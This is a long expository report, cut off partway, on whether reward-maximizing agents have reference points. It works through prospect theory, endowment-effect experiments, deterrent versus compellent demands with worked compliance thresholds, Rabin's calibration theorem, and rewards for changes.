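# Do reward-maximizing agents have a reference point? State utilities, rewards for change and impact baselines when an agent faces a demand

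## What is a reference point, and why does it matter when someone makes a demand?

A reference point is a state, expectation or default against which an agent judges outcomes to be gains or losses. Psychologists and economists use the idea to explain why people often ask far more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it. Political scientists apply it to threats. If giving something up matters more to people than going without it, then "give this up, or I will harm you" should meet more resistance than "do not take this, or I will harm you", even when the thing and the harm are the same.

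The question here is whether anything similar holds for agents that maximize reward, such as programs trained by reinforcement learning. If an agent ranks only states of the world, its ranking should not depend on which side of the transaction it starts on. But designers often reward changes in the world, or subtract penalties for departing from a baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Such a baseline resembles a reference point but is not always one, so we need some terms and a test to tell when it is.

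### Agents, states and rewards

An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a person, a government or a program. A state is a description of the world at one moment, complete enough to determine what can happen next and how likely each possibility is. It includes who holds a disputed object and whether a threatened harm has already happened. Each action takes the world from one state to another, and chance often affects which state comes next.

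Reinforcement learning is a way of training a program by trial and error. After each step the program receives a reward, which is simply a number, and training shifts its behavior toward actions that bring in more reward over time. The sum of the rewards is the return. Later rewards usually count for less, by a factor γ (gamma) per step, so a run of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on has the return

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

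With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives as r₃ adds 8.1.

Utility, a term from economics and decision theory, is a number attached to an outcome, such that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. When outcomes depend on chance, the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A *state utility* assigns a number to each state of the world, regardless of which state the agent started in or what path it took.

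A designer can reward an agent for the state it is in, for the change since the last step, or for keeping the world close to some comparison world. In each case the agent will maximize its return, so knowing that an agent maximizes reward doesn't tell us whether it has a reference point.

### Prospect theory

The standard theory of choice long treated people, too, as if they ranked final states. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) illustrated this with a $20 bet on a fair coin. On the standard account, a person with wealth W compares W with an even chance of W + $20 or W − $20. They found this psychologically unrealistic, because someone weighing such a bet thinks about winning or losing $20 and rarely about total wealth.

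Their alternative, prospect theory, puts changes from a neutral point where the standard theory has states of wealth. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, wrote the value of a gain or loss x as

v(x) = x^a for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^a for losses.

Zero is the reference point. The factor λ (lambda) is the extra weight on losses, and *loss aversion* means that λ is above 1. An exponent below 1 gives *diminishing sensitivity*, meaning that each further unit gained or lost matters less than the one before. Gains and losses could have different exponents, but the median estimates were the same. The theory also includes probability weighting, since people tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are, and moderate and high ones as smaller.

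Tversky and Kahneman estimated these parameters by having 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure sums of money over three one-hour sessions. The median exponent was 0.88 and the median λ was 2.25. Loss aversion is visible even without curve-fitting. The median student wanted an even chance of winning $202 before accepting an even chance of losing $100, and wanted $61 when the possible loss was $25.

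Diminishing sensitivity makes people more willing to gamble to avoid a sure loss, which will matter for threats. If the second $100 lost hurts less than the first, a sure loss of $100 looks worse than an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. When the more extreme outcome had a probability of a half or more, each of the 25 students mostly preferred the gamble if the outcomes were losses and the sure thing if they were gains.

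### The mug experiments

The *endowment effect* is the tendency to demand more to give up something because you own it than you would pay to get it. The economist Richard Thaler coined the term in 1980. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991) open *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* with a colleague who had bought Bordeaux at $10 a bottle. After the auction price rose to $200, the colleague would neither sell a bottle at that price nor buy another.

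Their best-known evidence comes from an experiment with coffee mugs in an economics class at Cornell University. The experimenters first ran practice markets in tokens, telling each student how much cash a token was worth to him or her. The price settled where supply met demand, and the number of trades came within one of the prediction, so the students understood the rules and could trade with little difficulty. The experimenters then gave a Cornell mug to every second student and ran the same kind of market again. Because the mugs had been given out roughly at random, about half of the 22 should have changed hands. In four rounds, the students traded four, one, two and two mugs. The median owner would not sell for less than $5.25, while the median buyer would pay no more than $2.25 to $2.75.

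An owner starts out one mug richer than a buyer. A second experiment, with 77 students at Simon Fraser University, removed this difference by comparing Sellers with Choosers. Sellers received a mug and marked the prices on a list at which they would sell it. Buyers had no mug and marked the prices at which they would buy one. Choosers also had no mug, and for each price they chose between receiving a mug and receiving that much money. At any given price, Sellers and Choosers therefore both left with either a mug or the same amount of money. The median Seller nevertheless valued the mug at $7.12 and the median Chooser at $3.12, close to the Buyers' median of $2.87.

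A test for a reference point keeps the available outcomes fixed, varies only the starting point or the history, and checks whether the choice changes. Comparing Sellers with Choosers does this, and the rest of this report uses the same test. Comparing Sellers with Buyers is a weaker test because their final outcomes differ by the value of a mug.

The reference point can be something the agent cannot keep. Kahneman and colleagues describe a question that asked people to choose between two jobs, one with limited social contact and a 20-minute commute, the other moderately sociable with a 60-minute commute. Of the people told they were leaving an isolated job with a 10-minute commute, 70 percent chose the first job, compared with 33 percent of those told they were leaving a very sociable job with an 80-minute commute. The old job was ending in both versions, so it affected the choice only as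 a point of comparison.

### Does loss aversion explain the mugs?

Kahneman and colleagues thought that an owner sees selling a mug as a loss, a buyer sees buying one as a gain, and losses weigh more than gains. They cite a follow-up in which students who had just received a pen could swap it for two chocolate bars. Of those students, 56 percent preferred the pen, compared with 24 percent of students who had not received one. The owners did not rate pens as more attractive than the other students did, so ownership seemed to make parting with the pen more painful without increasing its appeal.

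If the explanation is right, people who are more loss averse in gambles should show a wider gap between their selling and buying prices. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) set out this prediction, which can be checked person by person, in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*. Suppose a good is worth 10 and money counts at face value. A seller treats giving up the good as a loss of 10λ and asks for that much, while a buyer treats the money as the loss and offers only 10/λ. With λ = 2, the seller asks 20 and the buyer offers 5. In four surveys covering 4,000 American adults, Chapman and colleagues found the usual gap for lottery tickets but little sign that it was related to loss aversion in gambles. Some earlier studies had found the link, one among students and another in Germany with a physical object, so the question is still open. But Chapman and colleagues used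 a large, representative sample and measured both the price gap and loss aversion in money, so their result can't be explained by people being more loss averse about objects than about money.

Other critics doubt the experiments. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap*, argued that participants misunderstand the procedures for eliciting prices. In a 2011 reply to critics, they maintained that the right controls can make the gap for goods like mugs appear or disappear. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) also found no gap for mugs under those controls, but they still found one for lotteries. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, reported that they failed to replicate Plott and Zeiler's 2005 result.

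Owners may set high prices as a way of haggling rather than out of loss aversion. Smitizsky, Liu and Gneezy (2021), in *The endowment effect*, tried to separate the two by giving people an object and asking how much they would pay to keep it. Loss-averse people should pay a lot, but the study found no evidence of loss aversion. A post on the research blog Data Colada favors a related account by Weaver and Frederick, in which buyers and sellers both try to avoid a bad deal relative to the market price. In the post's own survey, which used a hypothetical situation, 82.5 percent of participants endorsed at least one bad-deal reason for their prices and 18.8 percent endorsed at least one loss-aversion reason.

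The gap between selling and buying prices is much better established than its cause. One theory that Chapman and colleagues think fits their data is that people are unsure what a good is worth to them and act cautiously, refusing to sell below the top of their range or buy above the bottom. This theory doesn't give losses any extra weight. A high selling price is therefore a reason to look for loss aversion in an artificial agent, but it is poor proof of it.

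### Which reference point?

In the mug experiments, the natural candidate for the reference point is what people currently have. Kőszegi and Rabin (2004), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, proposed recent expectations instead. An employee who confidently expected a 10 percent raise may experience a 5 percent raise as a loss, even though it leaves her better off than before. They also argued that we cannot tell from the experiments which account is right, because a student who has just received a mug presumably expects to take it home.

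Their model splits utility into two parts. The first, m(c), is the ordinary value of consuming c. The second compares m(c) with m(r), the value of the reference level r, and weighs shortfalls more heavily than surpluses. The ordinary part matters because people do not care only about gains and losses; someone who hates losing a mug may also want something to drink from tomorrow. When expectations set r, a shopper who expects to come home with new shoes counts coming home without them as a loss, so she leans toward buying. If she expects to buy nothing, she counts the money spent as a loss and leans against buying. At some prices, she will do whichever she expected to do.

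The default, meaning whatever happens if nobody chooses, can also serve as a reference point. Around 1990, New Jersey and Pennsylvania both offered drivers a cheaper car insurance policy with a restricted right to sue and a more expensive one with the full right. New Jersey's default was the cheaper policy, and Pennsylvania's was the more expensive one. In a study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, researchers presented each state's plan to a separate group. Of those given the New Jersey plan, 23 percent chose to buy the full right to sue, while 53 percent of those given the Pennsylvania plan kept it.

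The candidate reference points often coincide, so we can speak loosely of "the status quo" without confusion. But they can differ when someone makes a threat. *Prospect Theory and Coercive Bargaining*, which builds prospect theory into a formal model of bargaining, examines four types of reference point that might make sense in that setting.

### Deterrence and compellence

The distinction between the two kinds of demand comes from *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. A deterrent threat aims to keep an adversary from starting something, while a compellent threat aims to make the adversary do something. In this report, a *deterrent demand* is "do not take this, or I will harm you", and a *compellent demand* is "give this up, or I will harm you".

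Schelling thought compellence was more complicated than deterrence, for reasons unrelated to loss aversion. The main reason is initiative. A driver who parks across a road has made a deterrent threat and can wait, since any collision is now up to the other driver. To make the parked driver move, the other driver has to go so fast that he can no longer stop, which is harder to arrange. Compellence also needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can keep putting off compliance. It is also less clear how much compliance is enough, since "go back" doesn't specify how far, while "stop where you are" is clear. The target needs some assurance that compliance will end the matter, which is why, according to Schelling, ordinary blackmailers have trouble with compellent threats. Finally, compliance is conspicuous. A country that never invades its neighbor can say it never meant to, but the Soviet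 Union could not plausibly claim in 1962 that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway.

Later scholars added to the list. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, notes the widespread belief that compellence is harder than deterrence and collects four explanations: Schelling's burden of the first move, the fear that giving in invites further demands, wounded national honor, and loss aversion.

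Only the last of these involves a reference point. The others change the outcomes or their probabilities. A target that doubts the threat thinks the harm is less likely, and a target that expects a second demand no longer believes that giving in will keep it safe. Humiliation makes the outcome of yielding worse. An agent with only state utilities would respond to all of these, provided the states record the relevant facts.

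*Deterrence, Compellence, and Prospect Theory* (Schaub, 2004) compares two theories of choice with the conventional view that deterrence takes less coercive effort than compellence. Under expected utility theory, the two demands should be equally hard to enforce when the stakes and the threat are the same, unless some outside factor affects them differently. Prospect theory predicts that compellence is harder, because the target of a compellent demand stands to lose something it has, while the target of a deterrent demand only forgoes a gain.

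It can be unclear whether a threat is deterrent or compellent. Sechser recounts a scholarly dispute over American threats against China in the 1950s, which Washington saw as deterrent because they protected Taiwan, but which the Chinese saw as compellent because they would force Beijing to accept the division of its country. Sechser's own dataset of 210 compellent threats includes only those that demand a physical change to the status quo. That is a sensible rule for coding history, and "holding" a thing will have the same material sense here. But a target's reference point can differ from the material facts, and when it does, the target may react to a nominally deterrent demand as though someone were taking something away from it.

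### A running example

Suppose a good G is worth 10 to an agent, and someone threatens the agent with a harm worth −20 to it. If the agent complies with the demand, it ends up without G and without the harm. If it refuses, it ends up with G and suffers the harm with probability p. The demand is deterrent if the agent does not yet hold G and compellent if it already does. This is the only difference between the two cases. In both, the threat is equally credible, complying ends the matter, and nobody else is watching.

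The agent's *compliance threshold*, p*, is the chance of harm above which it gives in. If the threshold is low, a fairly weak threat is enough.

An agent with state utilities has an expected utility of 0 if it complies and 10 − 20p if it refuses, so it gives in when p is above 1/2. This calculation doesn't depend on who holds G at the start, so the threshold is 1/2 for both demands.

Suppose an agent has λ = 2 and codes G and the harm separately, each relative to what it currently holds. This example leaves out diminishing sensitivity for now. Under the deterrent demand, refusing brings a gain of 10 and a chance p of a loss that weighs 2 × 20 = 40. Complying changes nothing and counts as 0, so the agent gives in when 40p exceeds 10, which means p is above 1/4. Under the compellent demand, complying means losing G, which weighs 2 × 10 = 20, and refusing brings a chance p of a loss that weighs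 40. The agent gives in when 40p exceeds 20, which means p is above 1/2.

So there is a gap between compellence and deterrence, in the direction one would expect from Schaub's argument. It arises because deterrence is easier than it was for the agent with state utilities. Compellence is exactly as hard as before, though people tend to say that loss aversion makes it harder. The harm is also a loss, so once the agent holds G, λ multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels. Under the deterrent demand, λ multiplies only the harm. For any λ, the compellent threshold stays at 1/2, while the deterrent threshold is 1/(2λ). Loss aversion would raise the compellent threshold if it applied more strongly to G than to the harm. In the extreme case, with λ = 2 on G and no extra weight on the harm, the agent would hold out until the harm was certain.

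Separate coding also matters, though less. An agent that combined G and the harm before classing the result as a gain or a loss would count refusing the deterrent demand as a gain of 10 or a loss of 10, so its deterrent threshold would be 1/3. Its compellent threshold would still be 1/2.

Diminishing sensitivity to losses raises the compellent threshold. Under a compellent demand, the agent chooses between a sure loss of 10 and a chance of losing 20, the kind of choice in which the students Tversky and Kahneman tested preferred to gamble. With their exponent of 0.88, a loss of 20 weighs only about 1.84 times as much as a loss of 10, so the chance of harm has to reach 1/1.84, or about 0.54, before giving in looks better. Dividing this threshold by their λ of 2.25 gives the deterrent threshold, about 0.24.

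Those figures use unweighted probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman also calculated, using their estimated probability weighting, that a sure loss of $100 is as bad as a 64 percent chance of losing $200. This is the compellent version of the example with amounts ten times larger. Applying the same weighting to the harm under the deterrent demand lowers the threshold there to about 0.18.

| Agent | p* for "do not take G" | p* for "give up G" |
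|---|---|---|
| State utilities | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| λ = 2, no diminishing sensitivity | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Tversky and Kahneman's value function (exponent 0.88, λ = 2.25) | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| The same, with their probability weighting | 0.18 | 0.64 |

The last two rows are based on median answers from 25 students about modest sums of money, so they can't be used to forecast what a government or a program would do under threat.

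All the thresholds in the table use current holdings as the reference point. Suppose instead that the λ = 2 agent does not yet hold G but fully expects to get it, and measures outcomes against that expectation. Going without G is now a loss that weighs 20, and the chance of harm still weighs 40p, so the threshold for "do not take G" rises from 1/4 to 1/2.

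## Does an agent that values only states of the world have a reference point?

In the running example, the agent with state utilities gives in once the chance of harm passes 1/2, whether or not it holds G at the start. The general argument that such agents have no reference point goes like this:

1. The agent ranks outcomes and, when chance plays a part, takes the action with the highest expected utility.
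2. The description of an outcome leaves out where the agent started and how it got there.
3. The deterrent demand and the compellent demand offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities.
4. So the agent answers both demands alike.

We can write the conclusion as a formula. Let u(G) be the utility of ending up with G and unharmed, u(0) the utility of ending up without G and unharmed, and u(G, harm) the utility of ending up with G and harmed. Complying brings u(0). Refusing brings u(G, harm) with probability p and u(G) otherwise. The agent is indifferent when p equals

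p* = (u(G) − u(0)) / (u(G) − u(G, harm)).

With the numbers from the running example, this is (10 − 0) / (10 − (−10)), or 1/2. No term depends on who held G at the start. The formula also doesn't assume that the values of G and the harm are additive, so an agent that minds the harm more when it has G still has one threshold for both demands.

The argument is valid, so an agent that answers the two demands differently must break one of the premises. An agent can maximize expected utility, the standard model of rational choice, and still have a reference point, so the argument depends mainly on its other premises.

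### What counts as an outcome?

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences between gambles meet a few conditions will choose as if it were maximizing expected utility. O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2018) list the modern conditions in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*. The agent can compare any two gambles. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Its preferences don't jump when probabilities change very slightly. The last condition, independence, is the most disputed. It requires that if the agent prefers a trip to Rome over a trip to Paris, it also prefers a coin flip between the Rome trip and a bicycle over a coin flip between the Paris trip and the same bicycle.

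These conditions all concern gambles over prizes, but they don't specify what the prizes are. Rubinstein, in *Comments on the Risk and Time Preferences in Economics*, pointed out that the prizes need not be final amounts of wealth and can instead be changes in wealth. Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, note that this was already understood in the classic texts of the 1950s.

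The λ = 2 agent from the running example counts losses double, but it multiplies each value by its probability. Within either demand, it maximizes expected utility over changes, so it meets every condition on the list. Its thresholds are still 1/4 and 1/2. Of the agents in that example, only the one that distorts probabilities breaks independence.

To get rid of the reference point, we need a further assumption about how the agent's preferences at different starting points are related. Rubinstein states it for money. Suppose a person with wealth w has preferences between gambles L₁ and L₂, which add to or subtract from that wealth. The assumption is that the person has a single ranking of final wealth, whatever w is, and prefers L₁ to L₂ exactly when that ranking puts w + L₁ above w + L₂. O'Donoghue and Sprenger call this *integration*, because the person merges possible gains and losses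 with existing wealth. They say that economists who apply expected utility theory almost always assume it. One reason is convenience, since the same utility function then covers insurance, investment and gambling. Another is that economists often expect people to become less averse to risk as they get richer, which a theory that leaves out existing wealth can't capture.

An agent that doesn't integrate has a separate ranking for each starting point. *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences* (Munro and Sugden, 2001) develops a theory of this kind, in which preferences are conditional on a reference point. Such an agent's preferences can conflict over time. In Rubinstein's example, a person with $1,000 turns down an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11. Starting from nothing, the same person prefers an even chance of $990 or $1,011 to a sure $1,000, because the amounts are so similar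 that the risk hardly seems to matter. Now suppose the person starts with nothing, receives $1,000, and then gets a last chance to refuse the small bet. The person wants to take the bet before receiving the $1,000 but wants to refuse it afterwards. To predict what the person will do, we have to add an assumption about which preference prevails, because the separate rankings don't determine this.

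This conflict can't arise if the agent has a single ranking of final states. Designers therefore have a good reason to want integration, but that doesn't show that any particular agent has it.

### Rabin's calibration theorem

The best-known argument about this assumption is in the economist Matthew Rabin's *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), which shows that mild caution about small bets implies absurd caution about large ones. Cox and Sadiraj give a version of the proof with only a few steps.

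Suppose someone ranks outcomes by final wealth, values each extra dollar no more than the one before, and would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at any level of wealth above $100. Each dollar won is worth at least as much as an extra dollar would be after a win, and each dollar lost is worth at most as much as an extra dollar would be after a loss. Since the person turns down the bet, the $110 they could win must be worth no more to them than the $100 they could lose. An extra dollar after a win is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as an extra dollar after a loss. Wealth is $210 higher after a win than after a loss, so each time wealth rises by $210, the value of an extra dollar must fall to at most 10/11 of what it was.

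That decline compounds quickly. If a dollar at the person's current wealth is worth 1, then no prize can be worth more than

210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 210 × 11 = 2,310.

Going down, each step of $210 makes dollars at least 1.1 times as valuable. Losing $1,680, which is eight steps, therefore costs at least

210 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁷) ≈ 2,402.

So the person must turn down an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning a billion dollars. Rabin's own result, as O'Donoghue and Sprenger report it, is stronger, since the person must refuse any even bet with a possible loss of $1,000.

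Almost nobody is that cautious, but many people would turn down the small bet. Rabin concluded that expected utility theory doesn't plausibly explain caution about modest stakes. Rubinstein, and Cox and Sadiraj, accept the mathematics but think he blamed the wrong assumption. The proof assumes that the person ranks outcomes by final wealth, which expected utility theory doesn't require.

Cox and Sadiraj support this with the example of an agent that maximizes the expected utility of changes in wealth. It counts each dollar lost as 0.9 and a gain of y dollars as y to the power 0.9, with a small adjustment for gains under a dollar. To risk losing $100 on a coin flip, it must stand to win about $149, so it turns down the original bet. But it will accept a coin flip that loses $1,680 or wins $3,412, which is sensible.

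This agent has a reference point, because its choice between the same final amounts depends on how much it starts with. Its options are to end up with $99 for certain or to take an even chance of ending up with $200 or nothing. If it starts with nothing, the sure $99 has a value of about 62.5 and the gamble about 58.9, so it takes the $99. If it starts with $200, the same options are a sure loss of $101 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. The sure loss has a value of −90.9 and the gamble −90, so it gambles. The starting point matters because the agent becomes less sensitive as gains grow but not as losses grow. The agent isn't especially averse to losses, since its value function has no kink at zero.

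For the same reason, Rabin's theorem is weak evidence for loss aversion. Rabin and Thaler argued that loss aversion is a key component of any theory that the calibration argument doesn't refute. Cox and Sadiraj reply that if people are similarly cautious about bets with only positive payoffs, prospect theory has absurd implications too, and loss aversion can't prevent them because those bets involve no losses. They leave it to others to find out whether people are actually that cautious.

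Rubinstein (2006), in *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist*, makes a similar reply with an example that involves no risk. Adam, in the Garden of Eden, ranks streams of apples by how many he eats on each date. He is impatient, and would always give up two apples tomorrow for one today if he would otherwise have none today. Rubinstein shows that, by repeating this trade, Adam would give up an apple a day for the rest of his life, starting on day 18, for a single apple now. Rubinstein takes this to show that we need to be careful about what we treat as a final consequence, rather than to refute standard theories of time preference. He doubts that we can say objectively what is final for people, since most of us care about events after our deaths.

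If people integrate money they have just received with the money on offer, they should choose the same way whenever the final amounts and probabilities are the same. Dean's lecture notes *Reference Point Effects* (2022) describe an experiment that tested this. One group received 3,500 agoras, a small unit of Israeli currency, and then chose between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of gaining 1,500 or losing 500. A second group received nothing in advance and chose between 4,000 for certain and an even chance of 5,000 or 3,000. Both groups faced the same final amounts with the same probabilities. In the first group, 38 percent chose the gamble, compared with 54 percent in the second, so the people in this experiment did not fully merge the money they had just received with the money on offer.

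Integration is an empirical claim about people, and it is sometimes false. For an artificial agent, it is first a design decision, because someone has to choose what the agent's utility or reward depends on. If the designer chooses only final states, and the agent actually maximizes what the designer wrote, the premise holds.

### Can the past be part of the state?

One objection is that nothing so far rules out including the agent's history in the state. If we include it, any agent with a reference point can be described as an agent that ranks only states.

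The standard model of reinforcement learning is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and a probability P(s' | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s'. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier.

Suppose an agent judges each state s against a reference state r, so its reward v(s, r) depends on both. We can treat the pair (s, r) as a single larger state and add a rule for updating r. If the reference point is where the agent started, r never changes. If it is the agent's previous state, the new r is the old s. The pair can also include an expectation formed before the choice. In each case the next pair depends only on the current pair and the action, so this is a Markov decision process. In it, v assigns one number to each pair, and the agent only maximizes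 those numbers.

Here is the λ = 2 agent from the running example, rewritten this way. Each cell is a separate state with its own fixed utility.

| How things end | Agent started without G | Agent started with G |
|---|---|---|
| Without G, unharmed | 0 | −20 |
| With G, unharmed | 10 | 0 |
| With G, harmed | −30 | −40 |

The threshold formula gives 1/4 for the left column and 1/2 for the right, as before, so changing how we record the values does not change the agent's behavior.

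Cox and Sadiraj offer a similar model for money. Besides their agent that cares about changes, they describe one whose utility is defined over pairs of initial wealth and income. The two add up to final wealth, but the agent may value the same final wealth differently depending on how much of it is income. This model also satisfies the axioms of expected utility.

In the enlarged model, the two demands no longer offer the same outcomes, because being without G after losing it is a different outcome from never having had it. The original argument therefore doesn't apply. But if any difference in history can count as a difference in outcome, we could describe every agent as having state utilities, and the claim that such agents have no reference point wouldn't rule out any behavior.

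The claim has content only if we restrict the states. Before looking at the agent's choices, we fix a description of outcomes that leaves out where the agent started, what it expected and what would have happened by default. We then require any two states that match on this description to have the same utility, so the two columns in the table must agree.

Strictly, they only have to agree up to a constant and a change of scale. Adding 5 to every number in a column, or doubling the whole column, would not change any choice within it. The columns above can't be reconciled even so. On the left, having G is worth 10 and avoiding the harm is worth 40. On the right, having G is worth 20 and avoiding the harm is still worth 40. The ratio gives the threshold, and the ratios differ. (We can ignore constants here because the agent can't change where it started. If its actions could move the reference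 point, a constant might give it a reason to do so.)

The definition of a Markov decision process gives some guidance on which facts to leave out. A state has to contain whatever affects what can happen next. If G was damaged when it changed hands, or if the threatener now expects the agent to give in easily, the state should include that. The mere fact that the agent once held G usually affects only the agent's memory and utility. If a fact has to be included only because the agent measures its gains and losses from it, then including it builds a reference point into the state.

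This guidance doesn't settle every case, because an agent can care about the past without coding gains and losses. For example, an agent built to respect property might value keeping things it owns but place no value on having things it stole. It would defend its own G and leave other people's alone, which could look to an observer like an endowment effect. To tell the two apart, we can vary possession while holding legal ownership fixed, so that the agent owns G in both cases but has it in hand in one and in a warehouse in the other. If the threshold still moves, respect for property can't be the reason.

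### What the starting state puts within reach

Even with the right restriction on states, the starting point matters to every agent in one ordinary way, by limiting which states it can reach. An agent that already holds G can usually keep it by doing nothing, while one that doesn't has to acquire it and may fail.

The running example left out these differences, but actual demands often involve them. Suppose an attempt to take G succeeds only 80 percent of the time, and the threatener punishes the attempt whether or not it succeeds. An agent with state utilities then expects 8 − 20p from defying the deterrent demand, so its threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If it already holds G, its threshold under the compellent demand is still 0.5.

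Effort has a similar effect. Suppose moving G in either direction takes effort that subtracts 2 from the agent's payoff. Defying the deterrent demand now yields 8 − 20p, and the threshold is again 0.4. Complying with the compellent demand yields −2, because the agent has to hand G over, and the threshold rises to 0.6. An observer who saw the agent resist "give this up" more stubbornly than "do not take this" might suspect loss aversion. But the agent's utilities are the same in both cases, and the difference comes from the effort of getting from one state to another.

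Let F(s) be the set of outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, that an agent can reach from a starting state s. An agent with a state utility U picks the member of F(s) with the highest expected U. Changing s can change the agent's choice by changing F(s), but if two starting states give it the same options, it will choose the same thing from both, except perhaps when two options tie. A reference point makes U itself depend on s, so the choice could differ even when the options are the same.

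Dean uses the term "reference dependence" more broadly and lists transaction costs among its possible causes, along with loss aversion and the way people perceive differences. This suits an economist describing what people do, but we need to keep transaction costs separate because we can remove their effect without changing the agent's preferences. A tester could give the agent 2 whenever it moves G, or could ask it which outcome it wants and then deliver that outcome without imposing the transaction cost.

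Dean also mentions that owning something might affect its value through information, without any endowment effect. An owner may have learned that G works well, while someone who has never held it can only guess. A tester would have to tell both the same facts.

### Why a seller can ask more than a buyer will pay

Even an agent with no reference point can show a gap between its selling and buying prices, which is how the endowment effect first attracted attention.

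Suppose an agent has wealth of 100. Its utility is the natural logarithm of its wealth, so each extra unit of money matters less as the agent gets richer. Holding G adds ln(10/9), or about 0.105, to its utility, a value chosen to make the arithmetic come out evenly.

If the agent lacks G, it will pay at most 10 for it, because paying 10 leaves its utility at ln 90 + 0.105 = ln 100, the same as before. If it holds G, its utility is ln 100 + 0.105 = ln 111.1, so it won't sell G for less than 11.1.

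The gap arises because the seller, who has G and 100, is better off than the buyer, who has only 100. The seller therefore cares a little less about each unit of money and asks for more of it. At their respective prices, the two are choosing between different pairs of outcomes. The seller is choosing between G with 100 and no G with 111.1, while the buyer is choosing between G with 90 and no G with 100.

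A proper test has to offer the agent the same two outcomes from each starting point. Suppose the agent starts with 100 and no G, and chooses between receiving G and receiving money, like the Choosers in the mug experiment. It asks for 11.1 in place of G, just as the seller did. If it instead starts with 111.1 and no G, it will pay up to 11.1 for G, which leaves it with G and 100. Horowitz and McConnell (2000), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay and the Income Effect*, derive the general rule that, for anyone who ranks final outcomes, adding a person's selling price to their income makes their buying price equal to that selling price. The agent passes the test because its choice between any two outcomes is the same whichever one it starts from.

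The price gap also does not affect how the agent responds to a demand. Suppose the harm is a fine of 20, so that refusing may leave the agent with G and wealth of 80. The threshold is then 0.105 / (ln 100 − ln 80), or about 0.47, for both demands.

The size of this gap for the logarithmic agent depends on how much of its wealth is at stake. Here G was worth a tenth of the agent's wealth, and the selling price was 11 percent higher than the buying price. If the agent had wealth of $20,000 and would pay $5 for a mug, it would sell the mug for about an eighth of a cent more. Economists had reasons to expect small gaps in general. In 1976, Robert Willig showed that different ways of putting a money value on a price change usually give similar answers.

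But Willig was writing about changes in price. In 1991, W. Michael Hanemann looked at changes in the quantity of a good that people can't buy more of, such as a public park. As Horowitz and McConnell explain his result, the gap depends on how strongly demand for the good rises with income and how easily other goods can replace it. If there are good substitutes, a person who loses the thing can buy something else with the compensation, so the two prices stay close together. If there are few, a person may place a moderate value on gaining the thing but be unable to replace it once it's lost.

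For example, suppose the utility of wealth w is w / (w + 100), which rises toward 1 but never reaches it, and G adds 0.4. With wealth of 100, the agent would pay up to about 89 for G, but if it already owned G as well, it would want at least 800 to sell it. If G adds 0.5 instead, the agent would pay everything it has to get G and wouldn't sell it for any sum. In both cases the agent has a single ranking of final states and no reference point, so we can't tell from the size of a price gap alone whether an agent has a reference point.

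We can sometimes rule out this explanation by looking at how people respond to extra income. Horowitz and McConnell use an approximation due to the economist Robert Sugden. If a person ranks only final outcomes, the fraction of an extra dollar of income that he or she would add to the buying price is roughly

1 − (buying price / selling price).

For the logarithmic agent, this gives 1 − 10/11.1, or about 0.1, which is correct because that agent will always pay a tenth of its wealth for G. For people and mugs, the result is hard to believe, because it implies that someone who asks twice as much to sell a mug as they would pay to buy one should be willing to put $50 of a $100 lottery win toward the mug.

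Horowitz and McConnell applied this check to 45 studies, covering goods from chocolates and hunting licenses to the siting of nuclear waste. Selling prices were on average about seven times buying prices. The gap was widest for public goods, health and safety, narrower for ordinary private goods, and narrowest for lotteries and other forms of money. That ordering fits Hanemann's explanation, because there are fewer substitutes for safety than for a pen, but the gaps are too large for it. To explain them, people would have to be willing to spend, on average, 86 cents of each extra dollar on the good being studied. A 1 percent rise in income would have to raise buying prices by around 123 percent, whereas studies that measured this directly mostly found a rise of less than 1 percent.

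So wealth and substitution effects are real but far too small to explain most of the gaps found in people. A cleaner approach is to design the experiment so that these effects can't contribute. *A Test of the Theory of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Bateman, Munro and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of asking people to trade money against a good. They differed in the reference point they suggested and in whether people answered in money or in goods. According to Horowitz and McConnell, the gaps remained when income and substitution effects were held constant, which we wouldn't see if people ranked only final outcomes.

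## Does rewarding changes, or adding a shaping term, create a reference point?

Designers often reward an agent for changes. A cleaning robot might get a reward whenever a room becomes tidier, and a trading program might get a reward equal to each day's rise in the value of its portfolio. In the simplest case, an agent rewarded this way behaves just like one that ranks states, even though its rewards resemble those in prospect theory, where people value gains and losses rather than final wealth.

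### Adding up the changes

Suppose that whenever the agent moves from state s to state s', it receives the change in state utility, u(s') − u(s). Without discounting, its return over n steps is

[u(s₁) − u(start)] + [u(s₂) − u(s₁)] + … + [u(end) − u(sₙ₋₁)] = u(end) − u(start).

Every utility between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels (a telescoping sum). The agent can't change u(start), so it maximizes its return by maximizing u(end).

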